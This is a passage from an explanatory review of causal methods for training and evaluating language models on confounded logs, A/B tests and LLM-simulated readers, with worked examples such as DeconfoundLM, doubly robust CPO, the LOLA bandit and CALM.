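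More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because a site with a million properties would only measure the misleading 12 points more precisely. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about biased ratings of language models. It also describes a company that sends its hardest questions to its largest model, which may then look worse in the company's logs than a smaller model that received only easy questions.

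### What models learn from uncorrected records

Loghmani tested how easily a model picks up a false pattern, using answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a site where people ask about academic life and vote on the replies. Answers posted on Mondays score higher than answers posted on Fridays, but they are probably no better. More people are on the site to vote early in the week, so questions posted on Mondays score higher too, and view counts follow the same pattern.

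Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer. The greeting did not affect the scores, which people had given long before. A small model with 360 million parameters first learned to imitate answers from the site, then trained with DPO on 11,886 pairs of answers to the same question, with the higher-scoring answer marked as better. The table shows how often each word appeared when the model answered 3,000 new questions.

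| Stage of training | Answers with "Happy" | Answers with "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After imitation | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After DPO | 21.2% | 11.8% |

The 13.7% is about what imitation should produce, since roughly one answer in seven had the greeting. DPO then increased the frequency of "Happy" by half. When only one answer in a training pair came from a Monday, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a 52% win rate that chance alone could produce. Yet the formula used earlier for the spread of the word "shocking" predicts that, with Loghmani's beta of 0.1, even an advantage this small could raise the share from 13.7% to about 26%, so a bias too small to notice in the data can become obvious in the model's output.

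Comparing answers to the same question removed the effect of the topic. But the two answers were often posted on different days, whereas the variants in an A/B test run at the same time, so the day of the week could confound the comparison. Le, Nguyen and colleagues show in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that DPO can also inherit bias from topic, style and users' aims.

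This experiment is closer to how general assistants are trained than most of the evidence about headlines is. In 2021, Askell and colleagues trained a question-answering assistant using Stack Exchange scores in an early step, then human feedback. Loghmani left out the human feedback step, which might have corrected the habit. The greeting was also artificial, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such a pattern but not how often this happens with real data.

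A model can still learn something useful from historical records. To measure how much, Loghmani trained two versions of a 12-billion-parameter model on the Upworthy archive. One version learned from pairs of headlines with a clear winner. The other learned from only one randomly chosen headline per test and its click-through rate, as if Upworthy had never compared headlines.

Loghmani then evaluated both versions on the same pairs from other tests, using AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Here each case is a pair of headlines, positive if the first headline won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The version trained on pairs reached 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the version trained on single headlines.

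Randomisation alone does not explain the gap. The version trained on single headlines had only about 26% as many headlines to learn from as the other version. It also learned from raw click rates, which are a weaker signal than winners even in randomised tests. With more data and better labels, it might have done better.

Real records could easily be worse than these, because Loghmani picked the surviving headline at random and editors don't choose what to publish that way. If editors save their boldest wording for the biggest stories, a model will overestimate how many clicks bold wording attracts, because those stories would have attracted more clicks anyway.

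The success of Meta's AdLlama is the best evidence that non-randomised comparisons can be good enough for training. But Meta paired texts from the same advertisement, which removed many confounders, whereas two holiday lettings with different titles usually differ in almost everything else too.

### Subtracting the effect of a confounder

If a company has recorded the confounder, it can try to remove its effect before training. Loghmani's method, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the recorded outcome $R$ is a sum:

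$$R=g(x,y)+h(C)+\varepsilon$$

Here $g(x,y)$ is the effect of the text $y$ in the context $x$, $h(C)$ is the effect of the confounder $C$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The developer estimates $h$ and subtracts it from every outcome:

$$R-\hat h(C)\approx g(x,y)+\varepsilon$$

The reward model then trains on what is left. In the holiday-lettings example, the subtraction would remove the 10 points due to the price and leave the 2 points due to the word.

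$h$ is hard to estimate. The site can't just compare cheap properties with expensive ones, because the expensive ones may also have better locations and photographs. Loghmani used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the confounder but affects the outcome in no other way and is unrelated to the outcome's other causes. Suppose a city introduces a tax that raises prices by €10 on one side of a street, and bookings there fall by 2 points compared with the other side. If nothing else changed, the higher price caused the fall, so each extra euro lowers bookings by 0.2 points. The site can then use this figure to correct the records of all its properties.

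Loghmani tested DeconfoundLM in a simulation, where the true effect of the text is known. The texts were real sports headlines, but the outcomes came from a formula. Each headline's outcome depended on how positive its wording was, $s$, and on the popularity of its subject, $P$:

$$R=s+0.1P+\text{noise}$$

In an easy version of the simulation, popularity was unrelated to the wording. In a harder version, subjects with gloomy headlines were more popular, as when bad news about a team draws a crowd:

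$$P=t-10.5s+\text{noise}$$

The number $t$ depends on the team in the headline and is 1 for the West Coast, 2 for the central United States and 3 for the East Coast. Substituting the formula for $P$ into the formula for $R$ gives

$$R=(1-0.1\times 10.5)\,s+0.1t+\text{noise}=-0.05s+0.1t+\text{noise}$$

Each one-point increase in $s$, the positivity of the wording, raises the outcome by one point. In the records, however, the outcome falls slightly as the wording becomes more positive, because gloomy subjects draw larger audiences. Training on these records would not make a model write more positive headlines, but it could make the model mention East Coast teams more often.

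The table shows how positive the generated headlines were after reinforcement learning with different rewards. The bottom row shows what a model can achieve when its reward has no confounding.

| Training signal | Easy version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Recorded outcome | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Recorded outcome, with popularity as an extra input | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Outcome corrected by DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |
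| True effect of the wording, plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the harder version, the model trained on the recorded outcome mentioned East Coast teams in 1,119 of 3,000 headlines on average, compared with 490 for DeconfoundLM. Giving the reward model the popularity figure as an extra input hardly helped. The model could have used it to learn how wording affects the outcome at a fixed level of popularity, but wording and popularity were probably too closely linked for ordinary training to separate their effects.

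Loghmani does not name the instrument, but the team's region would have worked in this simulation. If headlines about both coasts are equally positive on average, East Coast subjects are 2 points more popular and have outcomes 0.2 higher. Dividing 0.2 by 2 gives the correct effect of 0.1.

In a later workshop version, Loghmani reports that under this harder kind of confounding, DeconfoundLM's headlines scored over 16% higher than those of ODIN and other methods. ODIN separates features such as length from the reward, assuming that they have no real effect on quality. A price does affect bookings, so the correction for it must be the right size.

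### Where the correction fails

The simulation suited DeconfoundLM well because the confounder was recorded, its effect was additive, and a good instrument was available. A company's records rarely meet all three conditions.

No method can subtract the effect of a confounder that nobody recorded. Hosts who pay for professional photographs may also write more polished titles, and if the site doesn't record photograph quality, the extra bookings will be wrongly attributed to the titles. For a general assistant, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar count user-specific factors among the confounders, and a company may know little about its users' expertise or reasons for asking.

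A good instrument is also hard to find. *IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as requiring creativity and knowledge from several disciplines. A small flaw in the instrument can cause a large error. Suppose the city spends the tax on better street lighting, which attracts enough visitors to raise bookings by 1 point. The measured fall is then 1 point instead of 2, and the site concludes that each euro lowers bookings by 0.1 points. It subtracts 5 points for the €50 difference in price and credits the word "affordable" with 7 points instead of 2. Huang and McCartan (2025) show that unrecorded confounding amplifies the bias when an instrument's assumptions fail.

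Double machine learning, which Loghmani mentions as an alternative, needs no instrument. One model uses the price and other records to predict whether a title will contain "affordable", and another uses them to predict how often people will book the property. The site then checks whether properties whose titles unexpectedly contain the word also get more bookings than predicted. This removes the effect of everything on record, but it works only if the site has recorded every important confounder.

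It can be unclear whether something is a confounder. Upworthy's average click rate changed from month to month, and subtracting each month's average would remove the effects of the news and the season. But Loghmani points out that the editorial staff may have changed too. If a good editor arrived in March and wrote better headlines, the subtraction would also remove part of the effect that the model should learn.

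The correction also can't supply missing examples. Even a perfect estimate of 2 points for "affordable" comes from cheap properties. If no host of a luxury villa has ever used the word, the records can't show how it would work there, but a model could still use the word for the riverside property. The site would have to try it on some expensive properties to learn its effect there.

### Adding unpaired results to a small set of tests

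A company may have a few A/B tests and many texts that it published without an alternative. Shankar and Fiterau, in *Combining A/A Data and LLMs for Improved Content Evaluation*, propose training on both. For the texts without an alternative, they would use the results of A/A tests, which show the same version to two randomly chosen groups. Companies run A/A tests to check their software and to see how much results vary by chance. If the two groups differ significantly in far more than 5% of these tests, something is wrong with the assignment or the analysis.

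An A/A test measures the click rate of only one text, so it has no winner or loser. Shankar and Fiterau therefore divide such texts into a group with higher click rates and a group with lower ones. Their method doesn't pair individual texts, but raises the probabilities of the high group as a whole by a larger factor than those of the low group. It also needs a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, because unpaired data constrain the training less.

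When few A/B tests were available, the extra data raised the accuracy of a Llama model by almost 5 percentage points. BERT, a much smaller language model, gained little. Shankar and Fiterau had no real A/A tests, so they simulated them by keeping one random headline from most of the tests in the Upworthy archive, much as Loghmani did.

Random assignment in an A/A test ensures that the two groups who see the same headline are alike. But the training compares headlines from different tests, which cover different articles on different days, so these comparisons aren't causal. A popular topic can put a dull headline in the high group. For training, the results are ordinary historical records with unusually reliable measurements. The gain of 5 points suggests that such records are a useful supplement when a company has only a few real comparisons.

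### Using an experiment to correct the records

Lin and colleagues developed a method that can use a biased prediction without adopting its bias, provided that some randomised data are available. Its simpler form, causal preference optimisation (CPO), uses only the randomised data. It estimates how well a new model's texts would do by giving more weight to tested texts that the new model is likely to write:

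$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{p(y_i)}\,R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is reader $i$'s response to the text $y_i$, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the experiment assigned this text, and $\pi(y_i)$ is the probability that the new model would write it. Statisticians call this method importance weighting.

Upworthy's test showed the cartoon and older-brother headlines with a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose a model would write the cartoon headline 90% of the time and the older-brother headline 10% of the time. Each of the cartoon headline's 120 clicks then counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each of the older-brother headline's 41 clicks counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. Dividing the total by all 8,235 impressions gives an expected CTR of 2.7%. CPO trains the model to raise this estimate, so the model becomes more likely to write texts that got good responses. CPO needs only texts with a numerical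 response, not pairs.

The weights can become very large. If the experiment showed a text with a probability of one in a thousand and the model would write it half the time, each response to that text gets a weight of 500, so a few readers can dominate the estimate. Weighting also cannot correct for texts that the experiment never included.

The extended form, doubly robust CPO, adds an outcome model $\hat g$ that predicts the response to any text and may learn from confounded records:

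$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{p(y_i)}\big[R_i-\hat g(y_i)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y)\big]$$

The last term is the average prediction for the new model's texts. The sum before it corrects that prediction for the errors the experiment revealed. Suppose the outcome model has learned from bad records and predicts a CTR of 2% for the cartoon headline and 3% for the older-brother one, which is the wrong order. The average prediction is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 3% = 2.1%. The experiment measured 2.9% and 1.0%, so the first prediction was 0.9 points too low and the second was 2.0 points too high. The correction is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 2.0, or about 0.6 points, which brings the total to 2.7% again.

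Statisticians call the estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either the probabilities or the outcome model is correct. A company that ran the experiment knows the probabilities, so its estimate is right on average even if its outcome model is poor. A good outcome model makes the estimate less noisy, because the large weights then multiply smaller prediction errors.

Lin and colleagues tested simple and doubly robust CPO on two randomised datasets. One contained social media comments that annotators had marked as hateful or not. The other contained short texts about the Hong Kong protests, along with readers' ratings from 0 to 100 of how far the United States should support the city. A Llama 2 model trained with doubly robust CPO wrote less hateful texts than one trained on predicted outcomes alone. On the Hong Kong texts, simple CPO did better than doubly robust CPO. Readers'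 ratings were hard to predict, so the outcome model may have added more noise than it removed.

Lin and colleagues then corrupted the Hong Kong data by reversing the sign of every rating, so that 60 became −60, and trained the outcome model on the result. This imitates hostile readers who flock to a celebrity's posts to complain. A language model that relied only on this outcome model became significantly worse. Doubly robust CPO, which also used the correct randomised ratings, improved instead. They leave explaining this improvement to future work.

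GPT-4 judged which texts were better in these comparisons. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with one another even less, at 0.17, so the task was difficult and the results are noisy.

The theoretical guarantee also held only approximately in the experiments, because Lin and colleagues replaced the known probabilities with estimates from a language model, which worked better in practice. The guarantee requires the experiment to cover the texts that the new model can write. Lin and colleagues expect gaps in coverage to be a minor problem if the model first learns to imitate the tested texts. The problem is likely to grow as training moves the model further from those texts, because the correction no longer applies and only the prediction, which may be biased, is left.

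### Large logs with a few randomised ratings

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, studied what a large log can add to a small experiment when choosing between finished models, a simpler problem than training one. Users often pick a model themselves. Someone who likes short summaries may choose a model known for them and then rate it highly, so differences in the log's average ratings reflect differences between users as well as between models.

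Jin and Syrgkanis separate what a model writes from how users rate it. A company can save its users' requests and run every model on them later to see what each would have written. It can then learn how the whole population of users would rate these outputs from a small experiment that assigns models at random. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under certain assumptions, the saved requests and the experiment are enough for a fair comparison. The log isn't needed for fairness and can only make the estimates less noisy.

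One assumption is that a model's output depends only on the saved request. This is reasonable for a single summary, but it fails in a long conversation, where each user's replies change what the model writes next.

The researchers tried several ways of combining the data on 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles. A language model judged the summaries, and the researchers simulated both the log and the experiment by drawing from these judgments. The table shows the average regret, which is how far the recommended summary's score fell below the best available score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

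| Data used, with 2,000 ratings in the log | 20 randomised ratings | 200 randomised ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Experiment and log together | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |

Adding the log to the experiment helped when there were 20 randomised ratings, but with 200 the experiment did slightly better alone. The differences are small, and chance may explain part of them. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, yet its regret with 20 ratings changed from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the researchers enlarged the log to 20,000 ratings.

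Using the log also did fairly little harm in this test, since the log gave good results even without an experiment. When Jin and Syrgkanis changed the scoring so that only excellent summaries earned a high score, average regret was lowest for the experiment alone (0.038), followed by the combination (0.042) and the log alone (0.048).

A second test, on fixes for software bugs, shows that a method can also learn the wrong features from a log. One method used the log to learn a compact description of each fix, based on properties such as its size, and then used the experiment to learn which descriptions scored well. This worked well when the score depended on those properties, but when it depended on whether the fix solved the problem, the method's regret was about 0.04 higher than that of the best method that used the log's outcomes directly.

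### What a small randomised sample adds

The value of combining the two sources depends on how biased the log is and how noisy the experiment is. Suppose a developer wants to know how often headlines with a person's name beat similar headlines without one. An estimate from a huge log has almost no random error but a bias of $b$ percentage points. An estimate from a small experiment has no bias but a standard error of $e$ points. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two, the expected squared error is smallest when the weight on the log is

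$$w=\frac{e^2}{e^2+b^2}$$

The next table assumes a true win rate of 60%, a bias of 5 points and randomised pairs with reliable labels.

| Randomised pairs | Typical error of the experiment alone | Best weight on the log | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | 66% | 4.1 points |
| 250 | 3.1 points | 28% | 2.6 points |
| 1,500 | 1.3 points | 6% | 1.2 points |

An estimate from the log alone would be wrong by 5 points, however large the log became. Combining the log with 50 randomised pairs gives a better estimate than either source alone. With 1,500 pairs, the log adds almost nothing to this estimate, though it may still help with rarer features that few of the pairs contain.

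In practice, the developer doesn't know the log's bias and has to estimate it from the difference between the log's results and the experiment's. With only 50 pairs, a bias of 5 points is smaller than the experiment's error, so the developer may trust the log too much. An experiment large enough to measure the bias well is often large enough to make the log unnecessary, at least for a single question. Combining the two is more useful when one experiment can correct the same bias in thousands of predictions.

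Randomised data also help to choose the training settings. Loghmani's model for single headlines had a penalty that kept it from learning patterns in too much detail. The best strength for this penalty was 18,000 when the model was evaluated on held-out historical records, but 50,000 when it was evaluated on real A/B tests. The held-out records had the same monthly ups and downs as the training data, so a model scored better on them if it had learned that monthly pattern. With the stronger penalty, the model's predictions followed the pattern less closely and ranked headlines better. Larger models generally needed a stronger penalty still. A company with no randomised pairs would have chosen the weaker penalty and could not have discovered the mistake.

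A company can make its future records more useful by randomising some of its ordinary choices. Suppose a site shows its favourite of five titles on 90% of visits and picks one of the five at random on the other 10%. The favourite is then shown with a probability of 92% and each of the others with a probability of 2%, and the site can log these probabilities for importance weighting. If randomly chosen titles get 10% fewer clicks than the favourite, the site loses only 1% of its clicks. The rarely shown titles will still take a long time to collect enough impressions.

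The small randomised sample is most valuable where the records have gaps. A letting site already has plenty of data on cheap properties with "affordable" in the title, so it should use its randomised traffic to test wordings that hosts of expensive properties have never tried. The records also contain no responses to texts in a trained model's new style, so the company has to show those texts to people to learn whether they work.

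## Can a model's predictions replace or shorten the experiment?

A live test takes time and traffic and loses some clicks, while a model's prediction takes very few resources. A company could therefore publish whichever text a model predicts will do best, use the prediction to shorten the test, or use language models to simulate the readers.

### How often models pick the winner

In 2024, Ye and colleagues showed GPT-4 all the headlines from each Upworthy test, an average of 4.4, and asked it to pick the catchiest. GPT-4 picked the headline with the highest click-through rate in 37.9% of tests. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised this to 40.0%, but examples with wrong answers worked almost as well, so GPT-4 learned little from them about what readers click. Fine-tuning on the results of 12,376 tests helped more. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B picked the winner in 46.9% of tests, and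 a fine-tuned GPT-4o in 48.8%. Ye and colleagues reported that random guessing would pick the winner in 33.0% of tests, but the numbers of headlines in their tests imply about 25%, so the models may have beaten chance by more than the paper reports.

The figure was much the same two years later, when the best model in Jung and An's November 2026 study picked the winner in 47.0% of headline groups. Their task was probably harder because they trained on older tests and evaluated on later ones, whereas Ye and colleagues split the tests at random.

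Jung and An tried several ways of improving commercial models' accuracy on pairs with a clear winner, but did not give these models whole groups. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 70.2% of a sample of 600 pairs when asked once, and on 73.7% with more reasoning and a majority vote over five answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 71.2% on the full set of pairs when the prompt included the ten most similar pairs from earlier tests, with their results. An open model with only 600 million parameters reached 83.2% after fine-tuning on clicks from real tests, so training on test results improved accuracy more here than using a larger model or a longer prompt.

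Headlines are a favourable case for this kind of prediction. Jung and An also tried to predict which short videos would get more likes per view. Given text from the videos' frames, their fine-tuned model was right about 78% of the time on new videos, compared with 58% for Claude Sonnet. But fine-tuning had no clear advantage in predicting how long people would watch a video. It also had no clear advantage in predicting which news article a reader would click, once the prompt included that reader's history.

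Test results are even harder to predict for web pages. Dooskin gave Gemini 3 Flash 330 website tests from the agency case library and scored its agreement with the recorded winners, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model scored 0.14 overall and only 0.11 on the tests with significant results. It agreed more with the unreliable labels than with the reliable ones, which Dooskin takes as a sign that the model and the people who compiled the library share assumptions about what ought to win.

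### Why the percentages can't be compared

Accuracy depends heavily on the task, even when the headlines come from the same archive. The table includes figures from an earlier version of Ye and colleagues' paper, also from 2024.

| Task | Guessing | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best headline in a whole test (Ye and colleagues) | 33.0% as reported | GPT-4, 38–40% | Llama-3-8B, 46.9% |
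| Best headline in a whole group (Jung and An) | 25.1% | not measured | Qwen3-8B, 47.0% |
| Better of two clearly different headlines (Ye and colleagues, earlier version) | 50% | GPT-4, 57–65% | Llama-3-8B, 83.4% |
| Better of two clearly different headlines (Jung and An) | 50% | Claude Opus 5.5, 72.1% | Qwen3-8B, 87.4% |

To find the best of four headlines, a model has to get three comparisons right. If it got each one right 80% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would find the winner in only 51% of tests. The pairs are also easier because the researchers dropped the close ones, in which chance often decides the winner. In the earlier version by Ye and colleagues, 39,158 of 140,655 pairs had a significant difference.

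Loghmani used AUC, which instead measures how well a model ranks pairs from different tests against one another. If the model's scores follow bell curves, Loghmani's AUC of 0.82 corresponds to picking the better headline in about 74% of pairs.

### How LOLA shortens a test

Ye and colleagues concluded that predictions could not replace tests, so they designed an algorithm, LOLA, that uses predictions to direct a test's traffic. First, a model fine-tuned on old tests predicts each new headline's click-through rate. LOLA then treats each prediction as if it came from earlier impressions. With 1,000 imaginary impressions, for example, a predicted rate of 2% counts as 20 clicks.

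The more the company trusts the model, the more imaginary impressions it assigns to the model's prediction. Ye and colleagues simulated a separate set of past tests with five values from 600 to 1,400 and chose 1,000, which produced the most clicks. Upworthy's average headline had 3,569 real impressions, so the real data from an ordinary test would outweigh the prediction.

LOLA then has to decide which headline to show each visitor. Like many bandit algorithms, it calculates an upper confidence bound for every headline, which is an estimate of the CTR plus an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance is large for a headline that few people have seen, so the headline gets a chance to prove itself. LOLA calculates one bound from the real clicks alone and another that includes the imaginary ones:

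$$U_1=\frac{c}{n}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}},\qquad U_2=\frac{c+mp}{n+m}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n+m}}$$

Here $c$ and $n$ are the headline's clicks and impressions so far, $t$ is the number of impressions in the whole test so far, $p$ is the predicted CTR and $m$ is the number of imaginary impressions. The constant $\alpha$, which Ye and colleagues set to 0.08, controls how much the algorithm explores. LOLA takes the smaller bound for each headline and shows the headline where it is highest.

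Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 2% for headline A and 1% for headline B, but readers prefer B. After 200 impressions each, A has 2 clicks and B has 5. The table shows the bounds at that point, and again after LOLA has shown A another 400 times.

| | A, 200 impressions | B, 200 impressions | A, 600 impressions | B, still 200 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
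| Bound from real clicks | 2.38% | 3.88% | 1.84% | 3.96% |
| Bound with the prediction | 2.40% | 1.82% | 2.14% | 1.85% |
| Smaller bound | 2.38% | 1.82% | 1.84% | 1.85% |

After each headline has had 200 impressions, an ordinary bandit would show B. LOLA shows A, because B's 5 clicks against A's 2 could easily be luck and the prediction is higher for A. But A keeps getting only one click per 100 impressions, and after about 600 impressions LOLA switches to B. If the algorithm used only the bound with the prediction, it would not switch until A had more than 1,300 impressions, because the imaginary clicks would keep A's estimate high. Taking the smaller bound therefore corrects quickly for an overrated headline, but it doesn't help an underrated one such as B, which isn't shown until the other headlines' bounds fall below its own.

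Ye and colleagues compared LOLA with a fixed test, an ordinary bandit without predictions, and publishing the model's top-ranked headline without any test. The fixed test divides the first 20% of the traffic equally among the headlines and then shows the leading one to everyone else. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA collected than each alternative.

| Average impressions per headline | Compared with a fixed test | Compared with an ordinary bandit | Compared with the prediction alone |
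|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

With 50 impressions, the average headline gets less than one click, so the choice of headline depends almost entirely on the model's prediction. By 1,000 impressions, there are enough clicks to start to correct the model's mistakes, and the advantage over the ordinary bandit shrinks.

Ye and colleagues tested LOLA in a simulation, so no visitor saw a headline it had chosen. They treated each headline's recorded click-through rate as its true rate and generated clicks from it at random. Some of the differences between recorded rates are due to chance, so treating them all as real exaggerates how much a publisher can gain by finding the best headline. The simulation also kept each rate constant, whereas a real audience changes during the day.

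### What adaptive traffic does to the training data

A bandit gains clicks partly by collecting less evidence about the losing headlines, which makes its data worse for training. A headline with a true CTR of 1.5% will get no clicks in its first 200 impressions about one time in twenty. A fixed test would keep showing the headline and correct the early estimate. A bandit may nearly stop showing it, so the early estimate is recorded as the final result.

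Changes in the audience cause a larger problem. Suppose two equally good headlines, A and B, each get a CTR of 1% in the morning and 3% in the evening. In the morning, the bandit shows each of them 500 times. A happens to be ahead by the evening, so the bandit shows A 900 times and B 100 times. On average, A ends the day with 32 clicks from 1,400 impressions, or 2.3%, and B with 8 from 600, or 1.3%. A developer who trains on the totals will teach the model that A is far better. Comparing the headlines within each period removes the error.

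Importance weighting, described in the previous section, could also correct for unequal traffic, but it requires the probability with which the algorithm chose each headline. LOLA always shows the headline with the highest bound, so given the clicks so far, every choice has a probability of 0 or 1 and importance weighting can't correct the results. Another bandit method, Thompson sampling, shows each headline with the probability that it is the best one, and a company can log these probabilities. But in Ye and colleagues' simulations, Thompson sampling collected fewer clicks than LOLA.

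LOLA's data also depend on the model's predictions. If the model underestimates how many clicks jokes get, LOLA will show few jokes, and the data used to train the next model will contain little evidence to correct the mistake. A company that wants both clicks and training data can keep a tenth of the traffic randomised, as in the previous section, and let the bandit control the rest.

### When simulated readers give the right answer

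Some companies want to replace the participants altogether. They describe a customer to a language model, give it a variant and record its prediction of what the customer would do. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, three researchers at the streaming company Spotify work out when such predictions can reveal the variant's effect on people. They borrow the idea of a surrogate from medicine, where a blood test may stand in for a result that takes years to appear. Here the surrogate is the model's prediction.

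The raw answers need correcting first. Using old tests with both human and simulated responses, a company estimates the average human response $Y$ for each model answer $Y^*$ and each set of recorded characteristics $X$:

$$\mu(x,y^*)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y\mid X=x,\;Y^*=y^*\,]$$

For a new test, the method collects model answers for both variants, converts each answer with the calibration function $\mu$, and compares the averages. The model's answers don't have to be right in absolute terms. If the model always predicts 3% where readers click 1.5% of the time, $\mu$ halves its answers.

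The corrected difference equals the human effect if two conditions hold, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy requires that the model's answer, together with the recorded characteristics, captures everything about the variant that matters to people. It fails if the model gives two headlines the same score but people click one more. Comparability requires that a given answer means the same in the new test as in the old ones. It fails if headlines with a score of 1.5% used to get a CTR of 1.5%, but a new style of headline with that score gets only 1%.

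The Spotify researchers tried this on 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. The question lowered the CTR by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's CTR ten times, and the average predictions implied a fall of only 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Spotify's blog post *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* stresses that such raw predictions are biased, not just noisy. Collecting more of them would therefore not correct the estimate.

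A simple linear calibration raised the estimate to 0.056 points, and two more flexible methods raised it to 0.072 and 0.079. The researchers conclude that flexible calibration closes the gap, because the remaining difference could be due to chance. But the two flexible methods recover only 62% and 68% of the effect, and 417 tests are too few to rule out a real gap.

A company can check the conditions on old A/B tests by fitting the calibration on some of them and subtracting the calibrated prediction from the human response in the others. The average difference should be close to zero for each type of variant. The linear method failed this falsification test by 3.8 standard errors, while the flexible methods passed.

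Passing shows only that the method worked for the old variants. A new variant may affect people in a way that the model's answers don't reflect, and data from old tests can't reveal this. The researchers therefore call tests on simulated readers "correct only by assumption" and recommend a small pilot with real people. The pilot should be larger when a wrong decision would have serious consequences or when the variant is unlike anything the company has tested before, and a large enough pilot is an A/B test.

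### How well simulated tests have worked

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, compared simulations with 67 past results from marketing tests at Amazon. For each result, they gave a general-purpose model the profiles of 1,000 real customers who had taken part in the test and asked whether each would click.

The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time. Agreement was also 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing, on a stricter measure that compares the probabilities of a positive effect in the real and simulated tests. But when Hut and Masoero turned the results into decisions to launch, reject or call the test inconclusive, the simulation matched the real test only 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The simulated customers reacted much more strongly than real ones, so the simulation often gave a clear result when the real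 one was unclear.

Showing each simulated customer both versions made the standard errors about 2.4 times smaller and raised the accuracy on direction from 65% to the 70% above. A real customer can't see both without the first affecting the response to the second. Hut and Masoero also asked the model to predict what customers had done before the test began, compared the predictions with the records and fitted a correction. In 16 tests, the correction reduced the squared error about 77-fold.

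The 77-fold improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the real effects were mostly small, so a forecast of no effect for every test would also have had a small squared error. The correction fits the simulation to how often customers click in general, not to how they will respond to a new banner.

*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026), from another Amazon team, reports higher accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated 935 customers and predicted the direction correctly in 75% of 20 tests of clicks and 80% of 20 tests of subscriptions. The team had removed tests with ambiguous results, which left 40 out of more than 90. Accuracy on clicks fell to 40% when the simulated customers rated each version separately instead of side by side. The team tried several question formats on only 20 tests for each outcome, so the best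 format's accuracy may be partly due to luck.

More detailed role-play doesn't always improve predictions. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, GPT-4.1 scored headlines from 188 Upworthy tests with a clear winner. It found the winner in 61.7% of the tests when playing a generic reader, but in 42.0% when playing a panel of ten people with different backgrounds. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), which covers a wider range of human behaviour, simulated participants showed no effect or the opposite effect in half of the comparisons where people had shown one.

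The evidence supports using simulations to discard weak drafts before a live test, but not yet to decide what to launch or to produce training labels.

### Sharpening a real trial

Predictions are safer when they support a trial with real people. *Can language models boost the power of randomized experiments without statistical bias?* (Ruan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes CALM, a method that removes some of the chance differences between the groups.

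Suppose researchers randomly assign patients with depression to one of two apps and measure their symptoms afterwards. The average score is 12.0 with app A and 10.0 with app B, so B appears to be 2.0 points better. A language model has read each patient's records from before the trial and predicted how severe that patient's symptoms would be with the same treatment. Its predictions average 11.4 for group A and 10.9 for group B, which suggests that group A happened to contain sicker patients. In a simplified form, the corrected difference is

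$$(\bar Y_A-\bar Y_B)-\omega\,(\bar P_A-\bar P_B)$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average outcome in a group, $\bar P$ is the average prediction and $\omega$ is a weight. With a weight of 0.8, the estimate becomes 2.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 points.

Bad predictions don't bias this estimate. If the model rated every patient 5 points too high, both averages would rise by 5 and the difference between them would stay the same. Random assignment ensures that other mistakes also affect both groups equally on average. The weight given to the predictions depends on how well they match the real outcomes, so useless predictions get a weight near zero.

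The full method estimates how the weight should vary between patients and uses only the part of a prediction that ordinary records, such as age, cannot explain. It also splits the patients into two halves and corrects each half with weights estimated from the other, so no patient's outcome affects their own correction. In simulations based on a trial of apps for depression, CALM's estimates varied less than those of standard methods. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a related way to narrow a test's confidence intervals with simulated users.

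In the simplified form of the calculation, using a model's predictions reduces the number of participants needed by a fraction $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25%, but a correlation of 0.1 reduces it by only 1%.

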